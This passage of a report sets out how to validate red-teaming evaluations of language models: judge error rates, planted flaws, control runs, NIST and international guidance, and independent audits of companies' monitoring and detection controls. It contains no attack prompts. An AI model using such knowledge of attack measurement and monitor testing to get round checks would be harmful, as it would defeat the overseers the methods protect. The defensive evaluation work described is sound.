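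Two teams that get different scores can find the cause by swapping one part at a time, if they share more than their final scores. Suppose one team measures 20% and the other 12%. The first team applies its judge to the second team's saved replies and gets 17%, so the judges account for 5 of the 8 points. It then reruns the second team's attack on its own system and gets 18%, so software, provider and chance together add about one point. The remaining 2 points come from the difference between the attacks. People can then label the replies on which the judges disagreed to see whose judge is more accurate.

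### Guidance for evaluators

NIST's AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST asked for comments on the initial draft between January and March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026), and the International Network's guide still cited that draft in July. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends stating uncertainty and avoiding claims beyond what the benchmark covers.

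NIST's draft of AI 800-2 concentrates on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to pay more attention to whether agents behave consistently. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that grading errors distort some measures more than others. For example, if the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified grading, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

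The International Network's guide gives more practical detail on record-keeping. It tells evaluators to record the model version, provider, all settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. They should also keep full logs of the model and the judge, and label which runs were for debugging and which produced the final result. But the guide leaves out red-teaming and says that tests of agents need additional methods, so it doesn't explain how to check whether an attack is strong enough.

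The guide also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This advice needs adjusting for robustness. The comparison can expose a badly served model, but a published robustness score may come from a weak attack, as it did for all 13 defences in the binarization study. An evaluator who finds a higher ASR than the developer reported may just have a better attack.

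The guide also tells evaluators to adjust their methods on one part of the data, typically 70–80% of the items, and to report results only for the rest. A break still counts if the attack was tuned to one particular request, because a real attacker can do the same. But validating the tool itself requires separate data. If developers improve an attack until it finds 60 planted flaws and then report its success on the same 60, they will overestimate the tool's sensitivity.

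NIST is also working on broader documents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. NIST has also outlined a proposed standard for AI testing, which it plans to submit to INCITS/AI, a private-sector standards committee. A procedural standard of this kind could make evaluations easier to compare, but it wouldn't provide a known value for checking a measurement tool, as a reference weight does for a scale.

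According to the International Network's guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the test, which is hard to demonstrate without validating the tool.

### What the US commitments ask of auditors

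On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that each company agreed to have an independent outside auditor assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. Under deadlines that followed in December, the companies are to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

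The commitments, as Crowell & Moring list them, and the December dates set no requirements for the auditors' tools. An auditor could read the company's procedures, confirm that a monitor is switched on and report that it operates properly, without testing whether it detects attacks. To test that, the auditor would have to stage known attacks and count how many the monitor catches, then run harmless activity and count the false alarms. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they could still add such a test.

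Crowell & Moring also cite new California laws that create a validation process for AI auditors. Checking an auditor's competence and independence is useful, but a competent auditor can still get a wrong result from a library with a hidden bug.

### A validation record for one evaluation

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to keep enough information for somebody to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. This invented record does the same for an attack on a customer-support chatbot:

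| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Tool and version | Attack program 1.4.0 with its commit hash; the judge's model, prompt and settings |
| Target | Exact chatbot version, provider and settings, with the input filter on |
| Threat model | A customer who can only send text, has ten attempts per request and knows that there is a filter |
| Known-answer results | Found 54 of 60 flaws planted in copies of the chatbot |
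| Judge errors | Flagged 30 requests, of which people confirmed 21; people found no successes in 100 of the 258 unflagged requests |
| Control runs | The same attack broke 61% of requests with the filter off; a marked test message reached the chatbot unchanged |
| Failures excluded | 12 of 300 requests, because the provider returned errors |
| Supported claim | This attack obtained forbidden help on at least 21 of 288 requests (7.3%) within ten attempts |

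For an agent, the control runs would also cover the starting state, the reset between runs and any connection to the outside internet.

The other entries show how much the 7.3% could change. With no successes in a random sample of 100 unflagged requests, the true share among all unflagged requests is probably below 3%, by the same arithmetic as for planted flaws. At 3%, there would be about eight more successes, and the ASR would rise to 10%. Counting all 12 excluded requests as successes would instead raise the ASR to 11%, before adding any missed successes. The 288 requests are also a sample, so the 95% interval around 7.3% for similar requests is about 5% to 11%.

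Dividing 7.3% by the 90% success rate on planted flaws would not reliably estimate the ASR of a perfect attack, because the natural flaws may be harder to find and the 90% itself has an interval from about 80% to 96%. The record also doesn't support claims about attackers with 100 attempts, or about the same chatbot with access to customers' accounts.

A record that includes the underlying numbers lets readers find mistakes in the result. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For violence and extremism, they report a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079 for Claude 3 Haiku, and give the product as about 1.15%. But a refusal rate of 0.806 leaves 0.194 not refused, and 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.15%. For sexual content they give 0.12%, but their own numbers lead to 0.90%.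 After correction, sexual content has the higher figure of the two categories instead of the lower.

Evaluators should also record the threat model, exclusion rules and planned analysis before the main run. Otherwise, they can decide whether a timeout counts as resistance after seeing which choice gives the better score. Committing to these decisions in advance is known as preregistration, and the International Network's guide calls it best practice.

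### When to validate again

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that changes a validated method has to find out whether the change affects the validation. If it does, the laboratory has to validate the method again. Usually only part of the work needs repeating:

| Change | Why the old validation may fail | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version of the target, or a new provider | The replies look different, so the judge makes different mistakes | Human labels on new replies, and planted flaws in the new target |
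| New or modified defence | The attack may target a component that no longer matters | Adapt the attack, then test it on flaws planted behind the new defence |
| New judge model, prompt or threshold | The true and false positive rates change | Score the saved human-labelled replies again, and label some new ones |
| New library version | Default settings change, or a bug appears | Known-answer tests |
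| Changed environment | Attacks may not arrive, or old data may remain | Control runs |
| More attempts in the threat model | The judge has more chances to flag a harmless reply | Judge error rates for whole requests |

Even a small change to a defense can require a change to the attack that tests it. After SABRE's designers added one rounding step, Carlini had to change the attack code to get a meaningful result.

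Some changes happen without notice, such as when a provider alters how it serves a model. Laboratories guard against drift by measuring a familiar object between full calibrations. An evaluator could likewise test the attack on 20 planted flaws before every evaluation. If the attack normally finds 90% of them and the flaws are independent, it will find 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so that result is a good reason to stop and investigate. This check would almost certainly detect a drop in sensitivity to 50%, but it would miss a drop to 80% nearly two-thirds of the time. It is useful for catching a broken tool between full validations, but it can't replace them.

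### Tracing old results to a fault

When a laboratory finds that a scale was faulty, ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to work out which earlier results the fault may have affected. The same duty would make sense for AI evaluators, because faults are often found long after a score is published. One fault can also affect several tools. The silent-success bug was in four popular attack libraries, and the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA affected two verifiers.

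Suppose a company has published 200 robustness scores, and a bug turns up in one version of a library. If the record for each score includes the library version, the company can search for the faulty version and may find that only 14 scores are affected. Without that information, it has to repeat all 200 evaluations or leave readers to guess which scores to trust. Recording the version of the company's own program isn't enough, because the program may have loaded different library versions in different runs.

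The work needed for the repair depends on what else the evaluator saved. If the judge was faulty, the evaluator can score the old replies with a new judge without running the target again. If an attack discarded successful pictures, the evaluator can recover them only from a log of every step. If the attack was too weak, someone has to attack the same target again. That may be impossible once a provider has withdrawn the model, in which case the evaluator should mark the old score as unreliable.

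Keeping every record of a test has risks, because chatbot test logs may contain working attacks and dangerous instructions, and agent test logs may contain passwords. Evaluators can publish the versions, settings and error counts, and let an auditor inspect the sensitive logs under restricted access.

### Cost and box-ticking

Validation with human labels for every combination of attack and target can cost more than the evaluation itself, so small evaluators may skip validation entirely. The International Network's guide acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to set priorities and calls how to choose them an open question.

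The simplest checks, which need no labelling, probably catch many of the worst faults. They include running a script that does nothing, running a script that breaks the rule on purpose, and rerunning the test with the defence off. Developers can also validate a shared tool once and publish the known-answer tests, so that each user only has to check their own setup. An evaluator who still lacks the resources to measure the judge's misses can make a narrower claim, such as "people confirmed 21 breaks", and leave out any estimate of the true ASR, which would be unreliable without that check.

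Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Caban proposes minimum values for agreement between raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works with any number of raters. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. Caban also criticises researchers for treating an older scale from behavioural science as a pass mark for AI judges. Teams could treat the new minimums the same way, raising their alpha by dropping borderline replies or by choosing judges that make the same mistakes.

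Thresholds are still useful for rejecting clearly inadequate tools. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance, so even a crude requirement would improve on current practice. An outside body could make the requirement harder to game by choosing the planted flaws, keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. Evaluators should also publish the measured error rates, not just the label "validated", because a judge that misses 15% of successful attacks may be adequate for comparing two very different chatbots but useless for showing that an attack success rate is below 1%.
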